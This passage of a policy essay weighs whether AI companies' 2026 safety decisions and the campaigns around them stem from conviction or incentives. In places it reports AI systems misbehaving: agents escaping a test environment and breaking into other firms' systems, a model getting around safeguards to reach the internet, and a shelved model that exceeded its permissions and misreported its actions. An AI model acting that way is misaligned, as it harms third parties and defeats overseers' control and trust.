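Anthropic gained something by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Customers boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI accepted them, and the refusal probably helped Anthropic recruit the kind of people who had protested at Google. But OpenAI had publicly supported the same limits before it signed, so Anthropic could hardly have counted on benefiting from a comparison with a rival. Of the five decisions, this one comes closest to a costly signal, because the expected cost was high and the reward was uncertain.

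Anthropic's decision to keep its limits on military use is a signal about surveillance and weapons, but not necessarily about catastrophe. Two days before Amodei's statement, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, saying that rivals would not do the same. Rivals didn't match its military limits either, but it kept those. One possible reason is that the limits cost Anthropic money but didn't slow it down. It could lose every military contractor and still train the best model, whereas a long pause would have ended the lead that it believes its influence depends on.

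### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model, Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

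The restriction therefore cost Anthropic about nine weeks of general sales of its best model. The lost revenue could be large for a company growing so fast, but it would be much smaller if Anthropic was short of computing power, because serving a large new model uses chips that could have served customers of the older ones.

The danger was at least partly real, though sceptics could call the whole episode an advertisement. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

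Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have pressed for the restriction on Mythos Preview. According to Axios, the announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, so official pressure came afterwards. Anthropic may still have anticipated that pressure. The White House showed how much a company could lose by alarming the government when it forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. A company that cared only about profit might well have restricted Mythos Preview to avoid lawsuits, official anger and blame for the first large attack, so the decision is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

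### OpenAI's pause and the scrapped Astra model

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios does not report how long the pause lasted or what it cost. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

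The word "forced" suggests that self-interest could explain the decision. An airline grounds its aircraft after an unexplained crash, whatever its managers' moral views, because flying on could bring another crash, a lawsuit and the loss of its licence. OpenAI was in a similar position, since it could not safely train a stronger agent until it knew how the last one had got out. Staff were also restless, but OpenAI was not openly at odds with them over the petition, and Altman said the company had helped to shape its wording. OpenAI's statement on the petition, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was less urgent than Altman's remarks because it placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

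The Astra decision was more deliberate. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its permissions and whether it reported its actions honestly. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

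By canceling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up an upgrade to a line of models it was already selling. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models only the week before. The cancellation came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, which would have been a natural place to announce the model. Customers had GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so they went without the improvement for perhaps two months.

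The faults also mattered commercially. Customers pay for an agent that does what they ask and tells them truthfully what it did, and one that hides its mistakes may cost them more than it saves. That gives its maker a commercial reason to withdraw it. But OpenAI also had an incentive to sell a sound product in 2024, when, according to a whistleblower, it rushed its tests of GPT-4o. By 2026 a faulty model could do much more damage, and OpenAI had just seen some of that damage.

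OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, although OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, spoke to the newspaper. A company that cancels a product mainly to impress people would normally announce it first. This makes a publicity stunt less likely, but the motive could still have been either concern about safety or ordinary quality control.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

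On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve weight security and the model's alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would grow if he was not satisfied by January. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from teams that train its models or run them for customers. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

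Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks would now bring as much progress as twelve did then.

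The delay probably cost Anthropic a moderate amount of revenue. The company kept selling its existing models, so it lost only the extra sales the new model would have brought. At the rate of the first half of 2026, six weeks of revenue came to about $3.8 billion. If the new model would have raised that by a tenth, the delay cost about $380 million, or more if revenue had grown since.

The six-week delay to the training run may barely postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found a median setback of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks is a slight underestimate. The setback is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic continued its other research. Its staff could keep improving training methods with the models they already had, and apply the results when the run began.

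The project's forecasts put other ways of slowing down in perspective:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic delays one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait before each new frontier model helps with AI research, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
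| From January 2027, companies put at most 15 percent of their computing power into improving capabilities | The intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI itself, comes about a year later |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The limit on computing power comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Larsen and Dean still think a year would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover. All these numbers depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but even large errors would not close the gap between three days and a year.

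A delay can make a company miss an important launch date while gaining the world almost no time, because the company's rivals carry on. Lifland's estimate therefore doesn't show that the delay did Anthropic little harm. But if research at Anthropic barely slowed, the company may also have lost less than six weeks of ground to OpenAI.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had lost any revenue or time. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes asked whether the company might just have finished one round of pretraining and be using its chips for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be egregious and that someone inside would reveal it. That is plausible for a complete fake, but less reassuring about a real delay that happened to suit the company, since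 there would be no lie to reveal.

Two of Anthropic's other measures may have lost it more revenue or time. It had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which delayed some launches, and it had limited its own staff's use of one model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic loses sales immediately when it holds back a finished model. It also can't easily replace the experienced people it moves away from building models, and their reassignment has no end date. Even so, the security work benefits the business by protecting weights that competitors would like to steal.

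Many people had been pressing Anthropic. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Jacob Coxon addressed them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Johnson also notes that voters had turned against AI in the midterm elections and that the new Democratic majority in the House of Representatives had promised to regulate it.

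Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45. The company had sold its shares at $83, and the price had briefly fallen below that the week before, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026), citing Reuters. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have been responding to something else. Nolan reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts dismissed. Either way, few investors seem to have thought the delay would seriously harm the business.

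### Testing the rival explanations

Six things could explain these decisions: the conviction of the company's leaders, pressure from staff, the wish to attract recruits, fear of liability, pressure from government, and a planned share sale.

| Explanation | Pentagon refusal | Mythos restriction | OpenAI's pause | Astra 6.1 | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
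| Staff pressure | Fits | Little sign of it | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Recruiting | Fits | Fits | Weak | Fits | Fits |
| Liability | Weak | Fits | Fits | Fits | Weak |
| Government pressure | Fails | Fits if Anthropic foresaw it | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Planned share sale | Fails | Fits | Weak | Weak | Fails in its simple form |

The dispute with the Pentagon is the most useful case for distinguishing the explanations, because the government was pressing Anthropic to give in and refusing made a share sale riskier. Conviction, staff pressure and recruiting remain possible explanations, and they are hard to distinguish at a company that hired many of its employees for their convictions. If Anthropic had given in, it might have faced dissent and resignations, as OpenAI did. But staff pressure alone does not easily explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week, since many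 employees had told outsiders that the promise bound the company. If staff pressure explains the refusal, employees must have cared more about surveillance and weapons than about the promise, or have come to agree with the new policy.

The timing of Anthropic's delay counts against the claim that the company slowed down to sell its shares, because it completed the sale on 19 November and announced the delay eleven days later. If it waited because it feared the news would lower the share price, it must have expected the delay to look expensive, which makes the delay a better signal. A stronger objection is that founders and employees still hold a great deal of stock, so they gain from reassuring investors and supporting the share price even after the sale.

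In September Amodei published a call for slower progress, which is some evidence that the delay came from conviction, since people who took him at his word already had reason to expect some kind of delay. But once he had made that call, doing nothing would have embarrassed him and given Coxon's supporters an easy target, so he also had a reputational reason to delay.

OpenAI's two decisions and the Mythos restriction are consistent with almost any explanation. In each case a release or a training run threatened harm that people could trace to the company, so a profit-seeking firm with good legal advice might have done the same. OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on 29 September, the day after it confirmed the end of Astra 6.1. The test results alone would have been sufficient reason to end Astra 6.1, though the timing is also consistent with government pressure.

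People noticed these five decisions because they looked like sacrifices, so they are not a fair sample of what AI companies do. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Mowshowitz answers that it sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, that it sometimes doesn't, and that events sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. Nobody can tell from the sacrifices alone how often the company chose the money instead.

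These decisions weaken the strongest version of the selection argument. No law required Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon, restrict Mythos or postpone its training run, and investors still gave it more than $81 billion. Caution may have brought in customers and recruits, so a defender of the argument can say that none of these decisions was a real sacrifice. But if caution can help a company this much, competition doesn't reliably remove the companies that practise it.

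### Incentive explanations that fit anything

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, so someone determined to explain every decision by incentives can say that the company delayed its training run to please investors. If the shares had fallen by 15 percent, the same person could have said that Anthropic was trying to win goodwill from the new Congress. If the company had started the run on time, the explanation would have been competition.

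In a milder example, Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei about the dangers of AI "reads as a positioning statement". Perhaps it was one, but a chief executive who plays down the danger or keeps quiet is also positioning the company. Readers therefore can't use the description to tell a sincere warning from an insincere one.

An event supports an explanation if that explanation made the event more likely than rival explanations did. Suppose that in October one forecaster gave a voluntary delay a 10 percent chance, because companies in a race don't stop, and another gave it a 40 percent chance, because Amodei had said they must slow down. The delay would then favour the second forecaster's view by four to one. Someone who could have explained either outcome equally well should get no credit for explaining the one that occurred.

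Incentive explanations often go wrong in how they define payoffs, since even a clear conscience can count as one. An analyst who adds a preference for caution after Anthropic delays a release, then removes it after Anthropic drops a promise, can explain any decision afterwards without being able to predict one. An analyst can avoid this by keeping the payoffs from one decision and applying them to the next. If fear of lawsuits explains why OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1, OpenAI should also hold back later models with similar faults, and it should be more willing to release a model whose harms nobody could trace.

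Explanations based on conviction can be just as hard to disprove. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on LessWrong, defends Anthropic by supposing that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake, even for people who are very worried. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right. But on this view a sincere Anthropic might race, pause briefly or call for everyone to slow down, so admirers can interpret whatever it does as good faith.

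January 2027 could provide a better test, if people commit to forecasts first. Suppose that by then Anthropic has not met its own standard for security and alignment, a rival has just released a stronger model, and Anthropic's shares are falling. Someone who believes in its leaders' conviction should expect a longer delay, while someone who thinks the share price decides should expect training to begin. Those who attribute the delay to government pressure should expect Anthropic to lose interest in waiting if legislation stalls in the new Congress, which takes its seats at about the time the six weeks run out. If training starts on schedule, all of them will be able to claim they were right, unless Anthropic has published its standard in enough detail for outsiders to check whether the company met it.

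## Effects on safety advocacy

An advocate who wants Anthropic to extend its training delay in January has to decide whom to press. If rivals and investors determine how long the company waits, an appeal to Amodei's conscience will achieve little, and the advocate should press Congress or Anthropic's competitors instead. If Amodei's convictions determine it, the advocate should try to persuade him and any staff he needs to keep.

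People who think incentives dominate companies' behavior tend to seek outside rules, independent evaluators and treaties, which can change the incentives for every company at once. Benton left Anthropic to join METR because he wants to show that independent checks are possible "so the incentives shift". He thinks that merely holding AI progress at today's pace could be a success. A treaty could also bind companies abroad, but countries would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could leak secrets.

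The same diagnosis has led other people to found or join a leading company because they think a careful competitor is better than a careless one. Such a company will struggle to attract the investors and skilled staff it needs if its leaders insist that everyone slow down until AI is provably safe. Critics of this strategy therefore expect even a careful company to end up opposing a slowdown. Anthropic's record is mixed. It dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, but on 4 June it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios.

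People who think companies respond to moral claims press for promises, condemn companies that break them, and ask staff to refuse work or resign. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this approach furthest, arguing that a company that closed would convince governments that it meant its warnings and show other companies that coordination might be possible. It concedes that one closure probably wouldn't bring about good regulation by itself. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, thinks companies often gain influence by leading the race instead, because the leader is the most credible party to offer a draw.

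### The choice in 2023

Around 2023, some advocates wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and that governments should limit the computing power companies could use for training. Others thought that policymakers and company staff weren't ready to hear this. They proposed if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, it will stop until certain protections are in place. This plan required tests that could detect the dangerous ability, and two young organisations, METR and Apollo Research, set out to build them.

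METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues for conditional commitments. People who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry could both support them, since they only had to agree on what to do if the danger appeared. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and presented them as a first step for companies, not a substitute for regulation.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) hoped that a broad consensus on pausing under certain conditions would make it easier to get well-enforced regulation. He would also have been hopeful about a moratorium, even one that was weakly enforced at first, because of the signal it would send to other countries, though he had "very low confidence" in this view.

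Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre from which METR grew, also thought evidence would make a pause easier to get. He suggested in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that very good policies could cut the risk tenfold. That figure depended on the chance of finding strong evidence of danger before a catastrophe, and he didn't know whether a pause would be feasible even with such evidence.

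The plan also depended on what tests could measure. Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* distinguishes a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could do something if it tried, from a safety evaluation, which tests when it would try. Hubinger thought developers could make capability evaluations reliable with careful engineering and some extra training to bring out a model's abilities. Nobody yet knew how to make safety evaluations reliable, so the commitments had to be based on capability evaluations.

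Some advocates of an immediate halt accused many people in AI safety of lying. They argued that these people believed AI had more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and that progress should already have stopped, but said something milder in public. The advocates saw scaling policies as the newest example. If they were right, policymakers seemed unready to hear these views partly because the experts hadn't stated them.

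### Where the effort went

Habryka revisited the choice after Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. "If-then commitments are dead," he wrote. He argued that the few companies that had tried anything like them had regretted it, that clear capability tests didn't exist, and that governments had shown more interest in regulating AI directly than in rules that would apply only after a future trigger. He was most concerned that the conditional plan had drawn people and money away from other work. He estimated that about 60 percent of the talent and funding in AI safety had moved to the plan, and called this the decision that had most affected where people in the field worked.

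Several people thought Habryka had exaggerated. Karnofsky replied that interest in evaluations predated if-then commitments and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, wrote that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic answered with a list of fourteen staff who had long been part of the AI safety community. Barnes admitted some overstatement but pointed out that many of the fourteen had never held a full-time technical safety job. Habryka considered this distinction fairly unimportant because he thinks the field needs organisers and communicators more than technical researchers.

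Habryka also revised his own figures, which were all impressions rather than counts. He had assumed that nearly half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic and that the scaling policy guided most of their work. After Karnofsky objected, he reduced the policy's share of Anthropic's work to between 15 and 20 percent. On those numbers, work guided by the policy at Anthropic occupies 7.5 to 10 percent of the field's talent. METR, Apollo and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would add to that, but probably not enough to reach 60 percent.

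Karnofsky and Habryka also disagree about what the past three years show. Karnofsky writes that political will to slow AI down was "well short" of what he had hoped for. He accepts that this defeated some of the original hopes for scaling policies, but thinks it counts even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause, since he had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. He also thinks that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where Anthropic's first policy implied the company should stop. In his view, the world would have lost years of useful alignment research and hardly reduced the risk, because the models of the time were not very dangerous.

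Habryka answered that he had wanted advocates to work on measures that slow companies down gradually, such as legal liability for harm, taxes on chips and moratoriums on new data centres, and to tell policymakers plainly that AI might cause human extinction. He had never wanted them to spend their time on a sudden pause in 2023. In his experience, almost all policymakers who think seriously about extinction risk conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. He said political support in 2026 was about what he had expected three years earlier, or slightly better.

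Karnofsky thought this comparison unfair because it compared a wide range of measures with one narrow kind of policy. He suggested comparing a campaign for an explicit slowdown with a campaign for scaling policies, or general support for direct regulation with general support for testing models and reducing the dangers found. In both cases, he thought the approach based on testing had achieved more.

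Neither of them can show what would have happened if advocates had chosen differently. Karnofsky treats weak political will mainly as a fact strategists have to work with. A critic of his essay replied that company heads help create political will, and that Amodei could strengthen it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Their disagreement repeats the dispute about incentives and duty. Asking for modest commitments is sensible if political will is fixed, but if it depends on what respected people are prepared to say, three years of modest requests may have helped keep it weak.

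Some who helped build the conditional plan have become less confident in it. Hubinger says the plan always depended on companies' policies turning into regulation. He now considers that extremely unlikely, so he thinks people should give the plan less weight. In *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an evaluator who wrote one of the tasks in METR's test suite writes that they are "less proud" of that work after seeing how people interpret research on general capabilities. The evaluator wants researchers to consider who will use their results, and for what.

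### The case for condemnation

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2025 that people who fear AI should say so plainly. He thinks that when speakers seem embarrassed by their own warning, listeners treat it as embarrassing too, and that speakers who present the danger as obvious and serious are more likely to be taken seriously.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller agreed with Soares but thought he had not gone far enough. Miller argued that people morally judge other people, not abstract forces such as runaway competition. In his view, parents would denounce anyone they believed was threatening their children, so an advocate who says that AI companies may kill everyone but won't condemn anyone who works there sounds insincere. Miller wanted the movement to stigmatise and ostracise the people who lead, fund, staff and defend the industry. Those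 who repented could redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their former employers and joining the opposition.

Miller's proposal conflicts with the usual incentive argument, which explains why decent people do dangerous work and so makes them harder to condemn. But stigma is also an incentive. If people lose friends and respect by working at a frontier company, the company has to pay more to recruit them. Miller compares AI with tobacco, which kills about 8 million people a year. He thinks tobacco workers have a worse reputation than AI researchers only because campaigners spent decades stigmatising their industry.

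One reply was that critics should condemn the work but not the worker. Critics can fairly tell researchers that their project might kill everyone, but calling them evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually or keep talking to people who disagree. Drake Thomas of Anthropic places most employees of AI companies somewhere between ordinary people with a vague story about doing good and principled people trying their best. He works on improving capabilities himself because he thinks doing so at Anthropic reduces the risk of extinction, but he sees about a 25 percent chance that this is a horrible mistake. He would reserve condemnation for particular acts, such as breaking a commitment or hiding one's beliefs to win favour.

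People with good intentions can still be at fault. Another participant pointed out that courts can hold a company liable for a harmful product even if it followed every safety procedure. Thomas agreed that critics could reasonably accuse many employees of negligence or wilful ignorance. This charge is serious, and it's easier to defend than Miller's because it doesn't require anyone to want a catastrophe.

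An alignment researcher at OpenAI doubted that the tactic would work. After the discussion turned to Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, the researcher called comparisons with Nazis abhorrent and said they gave no reason to engage with the people making them. People whom a campaign condemns have a reason to call it ineffective, so this is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. It still illustrates a risk, because people who take the danger seriously and follow the critics' arguments are among the easiest for the critics to win over, but also among the most likely to be hurt by a personal attack.

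Advocates can also ask for public honesty without condemning anyone. *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a LessWrong post, urges safety staff at AI companies to openly support a ban on superintelligence, so that everyone knows how many of them want one. One commenter did so at once and called the way companies now develop AI "completely insane". Another doubted that a ban is the best plan or that staff silence is a major obstacle to it.

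### Whether careful staff should leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio (2026) told those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He wrote that he had played down warnings about his own research for years because he loved the work, a habit he calls motivated reasoning, and he didn't claim to be better than the researchers he was addressing.

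Bengio accepts part of the incentive argument. He agrees that chief executives are constrained by shareholders, the need for profit and the race they believe they are in. He also concedes that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, and that this is a real reason to stay at the companies. But he thinks safety work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the claims that America must win because China would be worse and that one company must win because only it would act morally, arguing that none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

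The 1946 US offer to put atomic weapons under international control fits the incentive argument at least as well as the norm-based argument it is used to support. The US delegate told the United Nations that they were choosing "between the quick and the dead", but the plan failed within a year because, as Bengio puts it, neither side would step out of the race first. The delegates had heard moral warnings but had no way to trust each other.

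Unlike many appeals to resign, Bengio's letter offers researchers another place to work. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero needs researchers, so Bengio has an interest in persuading them to resign, but his offer also reduces what they would lose by doing so.

Two older arguments support leaving AI companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that competitive pressure changes what a company asks of its staff, who must comply or lose their jobs. Meanwhile, their presence makes the company look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealists, lobby politicians and sell products. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* suspects that employees misjudge their own influence. Almost everyone at a company expects to influence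 colleagues more than colleagues influence them, and they can't all be right. People also tend to underestimate how much money and prestige affect their judgment.

The usual argument against leaving is that the company will replace anyone who goes. According to Benton, safety researchers feel trapped between leaving their work to "less conscientious people" and staying to take part in enormous harm. Suppose a careful researcher would catch eight of every ten serious faults before release, and a replacement would catch six. If the researcher leaves, two more faults in every ten get through, so leaving has to do at least that much good elsewhere, perhaps by warning the public or strengthening an outside evaluator. The calculation changes if many people leave together, since a company can replace one specialist much more easily than fifty.

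Past departures haven't clearly slowed a company down. OpenAI lost many of its safety staff and went on releasing stronger models. By contrast, concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra ten days before Bengio's letter appeared. Those concerns might have had less influence if the most worried people had already resigned. Karnofsky has also come to think, from experience, that scaling policies do good mainly when a company has employees who believe in them, and those are the people Bengio asks to leave.

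The case for leaving is strongest for people who build capabilities or whose managers ignore them, and weakest for people who can stop a release. Bengio doesn't draw this distinction in his letter.

### The Pacing the Frontier petition

Employees can also stay and organise. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, staff at rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 a week later. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the effort (The Standard, *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*).

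The statement is an incentive argument made by people subject to those incentives. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and progress faster than anyone can understand or control, while competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but they don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause" but want to have the option later.

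Support varied widely between companies. Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's count from the evening of publication, which compares each company's signatures with its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

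In total, about 4 percent of these employees had signed. Some of the others may not have heard of the petition, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so the figure doesn't show that the other 96 percent disagreed. It is also far too low to show that most staff want a slowdown.

The petition may matter most because it let employees learn about one another's views. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. Staff who privately wanted a slower pace could now see that senior people at rival companies might want one too. In Bicchieri's terms, this is how people come to expect that others will follow a norm they would follow themselves if others did.

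The petition is weaker evidence of what companies will do. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so their employees risked little by signing. A company that intended to race could endorse it too, because it commits nobody to anything and leaves the next step to the government. Schulman wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government.

Soares thought the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. It opens with the claim that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this "is not guaranteed". If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commute. He also objected to the call for "security measures", which he considers useless against a self-improving superintelligence.

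Mowshowitz agreed that the wording understates the danger but defended it as deliberate. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is, or about whether to slow down yet, could all sign a request to prepare, while a stronger text would have lost some of them. The Future of Life Institute had taken the other approach in 2025 with an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. The prohibition letter is much clearer about what its signatories want, but the petition is harder for a company to dismiss because it comes from the company's own chief scientist.

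Politicians could also go further than the petition's text. On 4 August, the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) announced that he supported it and wanted "clear, mandatory rules of the road". A month later, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, without waiting for the government, and to let outsiders verify it. The reason given was that companies had the expertise and the "moral responsibility" to deal with challenges they had created. The letter combines the two kinds of argument well, since it bases the demand on duty but also calls for verification because duty may not be enough.

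### After the September resignations

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation four days after the date of that letter. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, PBS reports, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Fortune (2026) quotes him as arguing that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". According to Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026), Coxon had also appealed directly to researchers at the companies, asking whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

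Coxon's resignation prompted others to speak. Benton had planned to explain his own departure, and wrote that Coxon's announcement made him want to speak sooner. Bengio quoted Coxon's account of resigned colleagues in his October letter. In the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge in public attention to AI risk, which grew further when company heads called for a slowdown. Some of the attention was sceptical. In a report that Global News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from warning about their own products.

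It is much harder to show that the resignations changed what companies did. Fortune (2026) reported the day after Coxon's announcement that OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. It attributed these steps partly to the concerns behind the July petition. Both companies were also reportedly working on more powerful models. That same month, Amodei called for slower progress but gave a different reason.

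The resignations probably increased public attention greatly and were at most one factor in the companies' decisions. They came soon after the Hugging Face break-in and the petition, when people were receptive. Coxon might have reached far fewer people with the same words a year earlier.

### Evidence on framing

Coxon's thread combined a moral accusation with an account of a race, so it is impossible to tell from the thread's success which of them persuaded people. An experiment could separate their effects, but no published experiment appears to have directly compared a moral framing of AI companies' conduct with a structural one.

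Such a study would give randomly chosen groups the same facts about a company. One group would read that the company had failed in a duty, and another that competition had pushed it to take risks. Researchers would then ask how dangerous people thought AI was, how much they blamed the company, and whether they supported new rules. If support for a law was about 50 percent, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The study would reveal little about the few executives and researchers whom advocates most want to influence.

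The existing evidence is indirect. The experiments with the Community Game and the Wall Street Game changed only the name of the game, not an argument about who was to blame. Comparing the two open letters doesn't help either, because they made different demands of different people.

The arguments lead to different predictions. If Miller is right, people who read only about competition should find the danger less believable, because nobody seems angry about it. If Yarkoni is right, they should be more likely to excuse the company. But they might also be more willing to support regulation, since readers who instead blame two reckless executives may think replacing them would be enough.

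## Effects on law and policy

No experiment has yet shown which kind of argument persuades people, but written legislative records let a reader trace an argument over several months. The argument may appear in a statute's findings, where the legislature states why it is acting, or in letters and testimony, which committees summarise and answer. It can also influence the choice of legal tool, because a legislature that blames competition needs different measures from one that blames reckless executives.

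| Legal tool | What it does | Argument it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Makes a company pay for damage that would otherwise fall on others | Incentive |
| Outside audit | Makes a breach easier to detect | Incentive |
| Whistleblower protection | Reduces what an employee loses by reporting a danger | Incentive |
| Rule that binds every rival | Takes away the advantage of being the least careful | Incentive |
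| Ban | Declares that nobody may do something | Norm-based |
| Declared principle | States what a responsible company does | Norm-based |

Many laws involve both incentives and norms. A negligence lawsuit changes a company's incentives, but the court must first decide how careful the company ought to have been. The choice of policy tool is also weaker evidence of a legislator's reasoning than a letter, since a legislator may require audits of AI companies simply because banks have them.

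### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), combined a duty with several incentives to obey it. California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024. The final text covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

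The legislature's findings mention the benefits of AI and the danger of new weapons, but not competition, investors or a race. Anyone who read only the findings would conclude that incentive arguments had played no part. Yet several measures would be hard to explain if legislators had expected companies to do their duty unprompted:

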